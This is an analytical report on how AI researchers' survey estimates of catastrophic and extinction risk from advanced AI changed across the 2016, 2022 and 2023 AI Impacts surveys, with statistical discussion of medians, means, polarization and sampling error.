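# AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk in surveys before and after ChatGPT

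## What the surveys ask and what a change in views would look like

For more than a decade, survey researchers have asked AI scientists how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. A respondent's catastrophe estimate is the probability they give. The longest run of comparable answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sent to authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts kept nearly all of the questions the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so those two rounds allow a before-and-after comparison. Researchers' estimates could have risen or fallen together, diverged, converged or stayed the same.

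The early surveys began because people didn't know what the field thought. Some people worried that machines far more capable than humans might arrive within decades, and others treated the idea as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to know "what the distribution of opinions actually is", and sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

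Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the AI Impacts survey, gives two further reasons for surveying researchers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This would be some comfort to the public if it were true, and the way to find out is to ask. The second is that governments act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, so it is better to have guesses from people who know the technology. If many researchers sincerely give a sizeable probability of extinction, that is enough to show that some people in the field are worried, even if all of them are terrible forecasters. But a government that wants to act on the number needs the researchers to have some real insight into the future.

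It is doubtful that AI researchers have a sound basis for estimating the chance of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but nobody has a count of civilizations that built advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the main account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, warns against treating the predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth". The respondents are experts in AI but may have no special skill at forecasting. Their answers also differ so widely that most cannot be close to the truth, and small changes in wording can shift them. The catastrophe estimates are therefore evidence of opinion in the field, not measurements of risk. If they had doubled between 2022 and 2023, that would show that researchers had become more worried, but not whether the danger had grown.

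### The two questions

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it. A system that outperforms every programmer but cannot wire a house does not meet this definition.

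In the five-outcome question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. AI Impacts gives rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of "extremely good" and human extinction as its example of "extremely bad". The percentage on "extremely bad" is the catastrophe estimate. Extinction is only an example, so one respondent may count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad while another counts nothing short of extinction.

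To find out what people had in mind, AI Impacts added the direct extinction question in 2022, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains. It asks for a single probability, and it comes in three wordings:

- The general wording is about future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would mean that humans survive but lose their power for good.
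- The loss-of-control wording is about the same result, but with "human inability to control" advanced AI systems as the cause.
- The 100-year wording repeats the general one and adds a deadline, "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists it as new that year.

Each respondent sees one of these wordings, chosen at random. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording, which is called a framing effect. A consistent person would give the two narrower wordings a probability no higher than the general one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and the next 100 years are only part of the future. But each respondent answers only one wording, so the three groups' averages can come out in the wrong order without any individual contradicting themselves.

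The five-outcome question and the direct extinction question also differ in a way that is easy to miss. The five-outcome question takes HLMI for granted and the direct question does not. Write C for catastrophe and H for the arrival of HLMI at some point. The five-outcome question asks for P(C | H), the probability of catastrophe given HLMI. The general wording asks for P(C), and the two are related like this:

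P(C) = P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever arriving. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it arrives and 1% if it does not, since lesser AI could still do great harm. Their overall estimate, P(C), is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. They could consistently answer 10% to a question that assumes HLMI arrives and about 8% to one that does not.

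Neither the five-outcome question nor the general wording has a deadline, so a researcher who saw ChatGPT and decided that HLMI was twenty years away instead of fifty could give the same answers to both in 2023 as in 2022. Shorter timelines may well lead to higher catastrophe estimates, since there would be less time to prepare, but a researcher can change one without changing the other. The 100-year wording is more sensitive to timing, but it has no answers from before ChatGPT. Only the five-outcome question can link 2016, 2022 and 2023, because none of the three extinction wordings existed in 2016.

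### Fourteen months of events

The dates run as follows.

- 12 June to 3 August 2022: AI Impacts collects answers to its 2022 survey.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS put it at 100 million monthly users by January, according to HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4, a stronger model that scores higher than ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam, as Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'*, reported.
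- 22 March 2023: an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures.
- 30 May 2023: a second open letter, one sentence long, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
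- 5 to 24 October 2023: AI Impacts runs its 2023 survey. The first emails, on 5 October, only announced it. Invitations went out on 11 October to a pilot group and on 15 October to everyone else.

The preprint of the 2023 results, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds several items to this list: Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chat, the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the first moves toward regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

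A comparison of the two surveys can show that opinion changed during these fourteen months, but not that ChatGPT caused the change. A survey after ChatGPT but before GPT-4 and the letters, for example in February 2023, might have separated their effects, but AI Impacts did not run one. There is also no comparison group, since it would be hard to find an AI researcher in 2023 who had not heard of ChatGPT. A researcher whose estimate rose may have been influenced by ChatGPT, by GPT-4, or by seeing Hinton's signature on a statement about extinction. These may not be rival explanations, because if ChatGPT helped bring about the letters, their influence could fairly be counted as part of ChatGPT's.

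The same difficulty applies if the overall estimates did not change. Some researchers may have tried ChatGPT, seen it make silly mistakes and become less worried, while others may have read the letters and become more worried. These effects could cancel out, and the results would look the same as if no one had changed their views.

The 2022 survey is also an imperfect "before" measurement, because people who publish at machine learning conferences already knew about large language models. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI (2022) stated in its launch post that the model behind ChatGPT came from a series that finished training in early 2022, months before the survey began. ChatGPT was probably a smaller surprise to these researchers than to the public, so a small change in their answers would not be strange.

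### Ten invented researchers

Surveys summarize hundreds of answers with a few numbers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or halfway between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. A third useful number is the share of people who answer 10% or more.

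Ten hypothetical researchers give catastrophe estimates of 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%. The median is 5%, as it was in the real answers to the five-outcome question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean is 9%, and four of the ten say 10% or more. A year later, a survey team asks the same ten people again. The table gives four things that might have happened.

| What happened | The ten answers a year later (%) | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
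|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 5 points | 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35 | 10% | 14% | 60% |
| The group polarizes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 25, 30, 40, 55 | 5% | 16% | 40% |
| The group draws together | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| Nothing changes | 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 | 5% | 9% | 40% |

The median is 5% in every case except the general rise. Someone who saw only that median could rule out that case but could not tell the other three apart.

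The mean does better, but it is easy to misread. It rises more when the group polarizes, with more people at both the low and the high end, than when everybody becomes more worried. In the polarized case, the number of people at zero doubles from two to four, and the number at 20% or above also doubles. The mean rises because nobody can go below zero. The two people who became less worried could lower their answers by only 2 and 3 points, while the four at the top raised theirs by a total of 75 points. A headline saying that researchers had become more worried would be true of only four of the ten and would leave out the two who had become less worried.

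When the group's estimates converge, four of the ten people raise theirs and four lower theirs. The mean still falls from 9% to 6% because the decreases are larger, and the share of people at 10% or more halves. Someone who saw only those two changes could conclude that the field as a whole had become less worried.

These results depend on the made-up numbers. If the two people at 5% in the polarized group had moved to 20%, the median would have risen to 20%, because the median of a divided group depends on the few people left in the middle. Seeing how views changed requires the full set of answers, or at least the share of people at each end.

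A survey's margin of error measures how precisely the survey has estimated the average. It shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree, so a narrower margin doesn't show that their views have converged. Grace and colleagues make this point about the forecasts for the arrival of HLMI in their surveys. The band around the 2023 average is narrower than the 2022 band because the sample was larger, and the respondents' predictions had not converged.

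### When the total stands still and people do not

Now suppose the ten researchers swap answers, the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The person who said 30% now says 0%, and one of the two who said 0% now says 30%. Four people have raised their estimates, four have lowered them, and the two at 5% have not changed theirs. The median is still 5%, the mean is still 9%, and four people still say 10% or more. The full set of answers is also the same, so the changes can be detected only by knowing who gave which answer.

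The comparison between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys is a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time. It can show change in the group but not in individuals. The two samples will also differ somewhat by chance, even if views in the field have not changed.

A panel, which questions the same people more than once, can show who changed their mind. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, ran a very short one at Harvard in March 2026. They polled the audience before and after a talk and discussion on a book Soares had co-written, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people they could match across the two polls, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean alone doesn't show that 54 of them gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Of the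 ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up. The levels don't indicate what AI researchers think, because the respondents were members of the public who had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

Panels lose members between rounds. In that audience, 129 people answered before the event and 113 after it, and 40 of the first group could not be matched to a second answer, even though the whole thing took about an hour. Losses are likely to be worse over several years, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. AI Impacts built a panel into its 2022 round by writing again to everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a related 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, and giving them the questions they had answered before. All three surveys came before ChatGPT, so that panel cannot show who changed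 their mind after it.

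## The same questionnaire in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has no panel of researchers surveyed both before and after the release of ChatGPT, so it can only compare one sample with the next. The questions barely changed between rounds, but the 2023 survey invited researchers who had published at any of six venues, up from two. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues answered much like the full sample.

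The table sets out the main results. For the five-outcome question in 2016, Grace and colleagues give only medians.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad": mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad": share answering 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Five-outcome question, "extremely good": median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
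| Five-outcome question: number of answers | – | 559 | 2,704 |
| Direct extinction question, general wording: median, mean (answers) | not asked | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Direct extinction question, loss-of-control wording: median, mean (answers) | not asked | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| Direct extinction question, 100-year wording: median, mean (answers) | not asked | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |
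| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (answers) | 2061 (259) | 2060 (461) | 2047 (1,714) |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research (answers) | 49% (167) | 68% (263) | 70% (1,329) |

### The catastrophe estimates

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years, partly because people answer in round numbers. Based on the shares Grace and colleagues report in the preprint, 42% of respondents in 2023 put less than 5% on "extremely bad", 20% put at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% put 10% or more. The median stays in the middle group unless one of the other two grows past half of respondents. In 2022, 48% of respondents put 10% or more, so the median was close to jumping from 5% to 10%. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, and the median was still 5%.

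The direct extinction question has the same quirk: a difference of four percentage points in the share of people answering 10% or more doubled the median. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw the general wording answered 10% or more, and their median was 5%. Among those who saw the loss-of-control wording, 51% answered 10% or more, and their median was 10%.

On the five-outcome question, researchers' mean estimate for "extremely bad" fell from 14% before ChatGPT to 9% after it, which is not what one would expect from the open letters of 2023.

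The means for "extremely bad" and "extremely good" both fell. Because the five means add up to 100%, the combined share for the three outcomes in between rose. The 2023 respondents therefore expected somewhat less extreme outcomes from HLMI, rather than simply better ones. Grace and colleagues call the shift slight.

Optimism had fallen more between 2016 and 2022, when the median for "extremely good" halved from 20% to 10%. It was still 10% in 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused the earlier fall in optimism, since it came out after the 2022 survey.

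The mean catastrophe estimate fell, but answers to the direct extinction question changed little. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% with the general wording and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% with the loss-of-control wording. Neither median changed. The five-outcome question and the general wording had given similar means in 2022, 14% and 15.7%, but these were about seven points apart in 2023.

Differences in who answered the two questions are unlikely to explain that gap. According to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents in 2023 answered one of the two questions (the five-outcome question and the direct extinction question) and 95% answered the other, so the two groups were nearly the same. If the new sample had simply contained fewer worried people, answers to the direct question should have shown less worry too. Whether researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023 therefore depends on which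 question one trusts, but neither provides evidence that they became much more worried.

### How much could be chance

The standard error is the usual measure of how far a survey result tends to stray by chance. For a share p among n people, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The share of respondents who put at least 10% on "extremely bad" fell from 48% of 559 people in 2022 to 38% of 2,704 people in 2023. The standard errors are 2.1 and 0.9 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference. The 10-point drop is more than four times that. If views in the field had not changed, sampling error alone would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one in ten thousand pairs of surveys. The 95% range for the true drop is about 5.5 to 14.5 points.

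The 5-point drop in the mean passes a similar test. The usual calculation needs the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers scatter, but an upper limit on it is enough here. Answers that average 14% scatter most if 14% of people say 100% and everyone else says 0%. If the answers in both years were that scattered, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points, about a third of the drop. The real answers scatter less, so the true standard error must be smaller.

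So sampling error almost certainly does not explain the fall on the five-outcome question. The fall could still come from a change in the kind of researcher who answered, which standard errors do not measure.

The direct extinction question needs more care because so few people answered it in 2022. The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports large standard deviations for the general wording, 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 points in 2023. Dividing each by the square root of the number of answers gives standard errors of 1.8 and 0.6 points, and the difference between the two years has a standard error of 1.9 points. The observed rise of half a point is well within that error. For the loss-of-control wording, the observed fall of 1.1 points has a standard error of 2.3 points.

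The direct question is unlikely to have missed a real fall in the means just because the 2022 groups were small. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.3 with the general wording, and from a fall of 5.6 to a rise of 3.4 with the loss-of-control wording. If these means had fallen in the same proportion as the five-outcome mean, they would have dropped by 5.6 points with the general wording and 7.3 with the loss-of-control wording. Both falls lie outside the ranges, the second by a smaller margin. The data are also incompatible with a large increase in worry, such as a rise of ten points in either mean.

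The share of people answering 10% or more is less sensitive to change. When that share is near one half, the standard error is 4.1 points for 149 answers and 1.4 points for 1,321, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points for the difference. The observed share would have to change by about 8.5 points to rule out chance by the usual 95% standard. A real change of that size would be detected only about half the time, because sampling error would put the observed change below the threshold as often as above it. The real change would have to be about 12 points to be detected four times in five. With the general wording, a ten-point drop, as large as the one on the five-outcome question, would go undetected about one time in three.

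The much larger sample in 2023 does little to help. If AI Impacts had collected a million answers to the general wording that year, the threshold would have fallen only from 8.5 to 8 points, because only 149 people answered in 2022. It is too late to collect more answers from before ChatGPT.

### Dates moved more than opinions about risk

The clearest change between 2022 and 2023 was in the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts asks for these forecasts in two formats. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible by each of three future dates. AI Impacts asks everyone to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the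 curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later, it was 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the 2022 survey.

Chance is again unlikely to explain the change. Grace and colleagues found a shift of 12.5 years (95% range 7.6 to 17.4) among people who saw the fixed probabilities, using a method that discards the most extreme answers. The format of the question strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023, the group that saw fixed dates put the 50% point 34 years away, and the group that saw fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. But even 34 years is sooner than the 2022 figure of 37 years for both formats combined.

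Other forecasts also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, though less consistently. AI Impacts asks about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2016 forecast was for the late 2130s, so part of this 48-year change reversed a move to later dates between 2016 and 2022. Researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of these forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Grace and colleagues also compare 18 of the tasks with 2016, and 15 of those had moved later.

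The date by which researchers expected a 10% chance of HLMI didn't move steadily closer either. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The date for a 50% chance did move much closer after ChatGPT.

Respondents' views about what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. AI Impacts asks how likely it is that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up further progress in AI, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. The median answer in all three surveys was about an even chance, which covers 41% to 60%, so changes within that range would not show. Medians also changed little on related questions that ask for exact percentages. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the median chance of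 explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years in all three surveys. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after HLMI stayed at 10%. The median for thirty years after HLMI was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

### Safety research and the alignment problem

Researchers' support for work on AI safety grew a lot, but mostly before ChatGPT. AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. It defined this as research whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. The share who answered "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

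The 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022, based on 167 and 263 answers, has a standard error of 4.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further two-point rise in 2023 has a standard error of 3.1 points and could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts gave half of the 2023 respondents a slightly different list of examples, which added research on bias in AI models, but Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers.

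Answers to this question are hard to compare across years because it asks how much safety research should be prioritized "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Society probably gave safety research more attention in 2023 than in 2022, after a year of open letters and government initiatives. If so, a researcher who answered "more" in both years was asking for a higher level in 2023. Support may therefore have grown somewhat even if the answers stayed flat. The rise from 2016 to 2022 would likewise understate the growth in support if safety research was also getting more attention in those years.

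The questions about Stuart Russell's argument follow much the same pattern. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, describes a problem in which a highly advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Many researchers call this the alignment problem. A system given a badly specified goal might pursue it very effectively and do great damage. In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. 36% rated it "harder" than other problems in AI, and 21% rated it "much harder".

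Respondents had given similar answers in 2022. Compared with 2016, they rated the problem as more important, more difficult and more valuable to work on. But even in 2023 they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Someone could consistently hold these views if they expect HLMI to be decades away, or think nobody yet knows how to make progress on the problem.

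AI Impacts also asks to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. If the events of 2023 had persuaded many researchers that those concerns were well founded, fewer of them should have blamed misunderstanding. The change was small:

| Concerns are due to misunderstandings | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
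| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

The share who chose one of the top two answers fell from 59% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. In 2023, 671 people answered the question, and in 2022 at most 738 did, since that is how many took the survey. The standard error of the difference is therefore at least 2.6 points, so the four-point fall could be due to chance.

More than half of respondents attribute other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding, and more than half also put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. These views can be consistent, because the question about other people's concerns doesn't specify which people or which risks. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. A researcher could think that most people worry about AI for bad reasons and still see a 5% chance of disaster for other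 reasons.

In 2023, AI Impacts introduced a question asking which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The pause letter had put this issue in the news six months earlier. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to what the letter called for. Without answers from 2022, we cannot tell whether the letter or ChatGPT had changed anyone's preference.

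### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but Katja Grace still described the results as "coming soon" on its blog on 31 October 2025. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since reported them. The 1,580 respondents had all published at top AI venues, as in earlier rounds. They numbered a little over half as many as in 2023, although AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time.

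The rest of the title is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" suggests that the expected date of HLMI moved closer again. "Unsafe" is harder to interpret, because it could apply even if researchers gave the same catastrophe estimates as in 2023. The title is therefore not enough to extend the comparison of catastrophe estimates beyond 2023.

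## Whether researchers' answers spread apart or drew together

The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys, but it could have stayed there even if researchers had split into two camps. In 2023, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, 38% answered 10% or more, and 20% fell in between. If 7% of all respondents had moved from the middle group to below 5% and 11% had moved from it to 10% or more, each side would have had 49% of respondents and the median would still have been 5%. The median also would not have changed if the people who answered 10% had answered 90% instead.

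In 2022, the median would have risen above 5% if the share of respondents answering 10% or more had been about two percentage points higher, compared with about twelve in 2023. A small shift in the 2022 answers could also have changed the median on the direct extinction question, where the loss-of-control wording had, oddly, a higher median than the general one. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the two groups of respondents may simply have fallen on either side of the divide between 5% and 10%.

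Rounding also hides changes among the least worried researchers. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that she suspects many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. A researcher whose estimate rose a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, might write 0% both times. The surveys can therefore show whether researchers left the low end, but not whether estimates spread apart within it.

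### The most worried respondents

Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, charted each person's answer from 2016 and 2022 as a thin column. The most notable change was a new "big black bar of doom" at one end. The share of people who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% to 9%. Even if only 150 people had answered in 2016, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. It occurred before ChatGPT and was not reflected in the median.

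It is less clear that the field polarized between 2016 and 2022. Polarization would also require more people giving low estimates of risk, and the typical respondent became less hopeful over that period, with the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halving. The figures fit a general loss of optimism, with a few people changing their estimates a lot, as well as they fit a split.

For 2023, the preprint by Grace and colleagues gives a slightly different figure: one in ten respondents put at least 25% on "extremely bad". Together with the mean, this allows a rough comparison with 2022. If everyone outside the top tenth gave the lowest answer possible for their group (0% for those below 5%, 5% for the middle group and 10% for the rest), they would contribute 3.8 points to the 2023 mean of 9%. The top tenth would contribute the other 5.2 points, which means an average answer of 52%.

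The true figure must be lower than that maximum, because people also give answers such as 1%, 2%, 15% and 20%. If those below 5% averaged 1%, and those from 10% to just under 25% averaged 13%, the top tenth averaged about 39%. In 2022, by contrast, the top 9% of respondents all answered 50% or more, so their average was at least 50%. The most worried researchers in the 2023 sample were therefore very probably less worried than the most worried in the 2022 sample.

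Together with the ten-point fall in the share answering 10% or more, this is strong evidence against polarization on the five-outcome question after ChatGPT.

But a smaller share of high estimates could mean either that researchers drew together or that they moved down as a group, depending on whether the share near zero shrank or grew. AI Impacts found that 25% of respondents put exactly 0% on "extremely bad" in 2022. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that 64% gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad", so at most 36% can have put 0% on "extremely bad". If the true share was 15%, there were fewer answers at both ends and the field converged, but if it was 35%, many more researchers than in 2022 put the risk at zero.

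The averages for all five outcomes, which AI Impacts published for 2023 in the same form as for 2022, show where the probability went.

| Outcome of HLMI | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
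| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The mean weight researchers put on the two extreme outcomes fell from 38% to 32%. Five of those six points came from "extremely bad", and the one-point fall in "extremely good" could easily be chance. The combined weight on the two bad outcomes fell from 31% to 27%, while the weight on the two good ones rose from 50% to 52%.

### How much people disagree with each other

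For the direct extinction question, the preprint by Grace and colleagues includes two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the interquartile range. The interquartile range is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the answer three quarters of the way up.

A standard deviation is hard to judge on its own, because the answers can't go below zero and tend to scatter more as the mean rises. One way to allow for this is to split the group's uncertainty into two parts. Write p for one person's probability of catastrophe and m for the mean of everyone's p. Then:

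m × (1 − m) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the uncertainty of someone whose estimate equals the group's average. The average of p × (1 − p) measures people's own uncertainty, and the variance of p (the square of the standard deviation) measures disagreement between them. Dividing the variance by the left side gives the share of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement. This share is 0% if everyone gives the same answer, and 100% if some people are certain the catastrophe will happen and the rest are certain it won't.

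For the ten invented researchers in the opening section, this share is 11% at the start. It rises to 27% when they polarize and falls to 2% when they draw together. The real figures barely moved:

| Wording and year | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2022 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | 37% |
| General, 2023 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 19 | 39% |
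| Loss of control, 2022 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | 42% |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 29 | 43% |

With only about 150 answers per wording in 2022, the figures in the last column could be off by perhaps five points by chance. A modest change in either direction could have gone unnoticed, but a change as big as the invented researchers' would have shown up. The identical interquartile ranges are weaker evidence than they look. A range of 19 points probably means quartiles of 1% and 20%, and a range of 29 points probably means 1% and 30%. These are popular answers, so the quartiles can stay at them even if opinions shift, just as the median stays at 5%.

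Researchers were already quite divided before ChatGPT, and on this question they stayed about as divided afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller share of high estimates on the five-outcome question, which nearly the same people answered in the same survey.

Two multiple-choice questions on related subjects don't settle whether researchers' answers spread apart or drew together. One asks about the importance of the problem described in Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals. Between 2022 and 2023, answers at both extremes became less common. The share of respondents who called it unimportant or not a real problem fell from 18% to 14%, and the share who placed it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%. The second drop would be nearly three standard errors even if only 250 people had answered in 2022.

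The other question was whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The share choosing "quite unlikely" rose from 20% to 23%, and the share choosing "quite likely" rose from 7% to 9%. These increases at both ends are small enough that they could be due to chance.

A short calculation would show whether answers to the five-outcome question spread apart or drew together. It needs the standard deviation of the answers for "extremely bad" in 2022 and 2023, and the shares of respondents who answered exactly 0%, at least 25% and at least 50%. It should also give separate 2023 figures for researchers who published at the two venues that the 2022 survey used, so that a change in the sample isn't mistaken for a change in opinion. AI Impacts has put the anonymized answers from both years online. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Tom Adamczewski has also reanalysed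 the 2023 survey and released the code, so much of the preparatory work is done.

### Optimists who expect some risk

Most respondents in 2023 fell outside the two camps that polarization suggests, one sure that AI will be fine and the other sure that it won't. Grace and colleagues classed 68% as net optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an "extremely good" outcome at least a 5% chance.

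Multiplying these shares shows that about 33% of all respondents were net optimists who put at least 5% on "extremely bad". In total, 58% of respondents put at least 5% on it. So more than half of the researchers reported as seeing a real risk of catastrophe expected AI to turn out well on the whole.

This also affects how to interpret a mean. A mean estimate of 9% could come from a field where everyone puts 9% on catastrophe, or from one where 9% of researchers are certain of catastrophe and the rest are certain of safety. Researchers in the first field could probably agree on some precautions, while those in the second would think each other badly mistaken. On the direct extinction question in 2023, about 60% of the uncertainty was doubt within individuals, so real researchers were somewhat closer to the first case.

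### Region, employer, seniority and gender

Answers can also diverge between groups, for example if researchers in companies became less worried while those in universities became more worried. Grace and colleagues compare several groups for 2023, and most of the differences in catastrophe estimates are small.

Answers were almost the same in industry and academia. Both groups had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 5% on the direct extinction question. Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for "extremely good" against 10% in academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad.

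Region of undergraduate study mattered a little more. On the direct extinction question, the median was 10% for respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. A difference of a few percentage points in the share of respondents giving higher answers could produce that gap. On the five-outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region, while the median for "extremely good" was 15% for respondents who had studied in Asia and 10% for those who had studied in North America.

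Seniority made little difference by most measures. The share giving at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes was 58% among all respondents, 59% among those with over 1,000 citations and 56% among those with over 10,000. But the share fell steadily with time in the field, from 54% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. The last group is probably small, so its exact figure deserves little weight. If the decline is real, newcomers were somewhat more worried than veterans.

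### An error in the figures on prior thought

The most striking group difference in the paper is probably a mistake. Grace and colleagues asked people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about them put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought "a little" or "very little".

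Another table in the same appendix gives medians for people who had thought more and people who had thought less. Most of these medians are impossible if the percentages are right, because when more than half of a group answers above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

| Group and outcome | Share above 10% | Median | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought more, "extremely good" | 41% | 15% | No |
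| Thought more, "extremely bad" | 71% | 5% | No |
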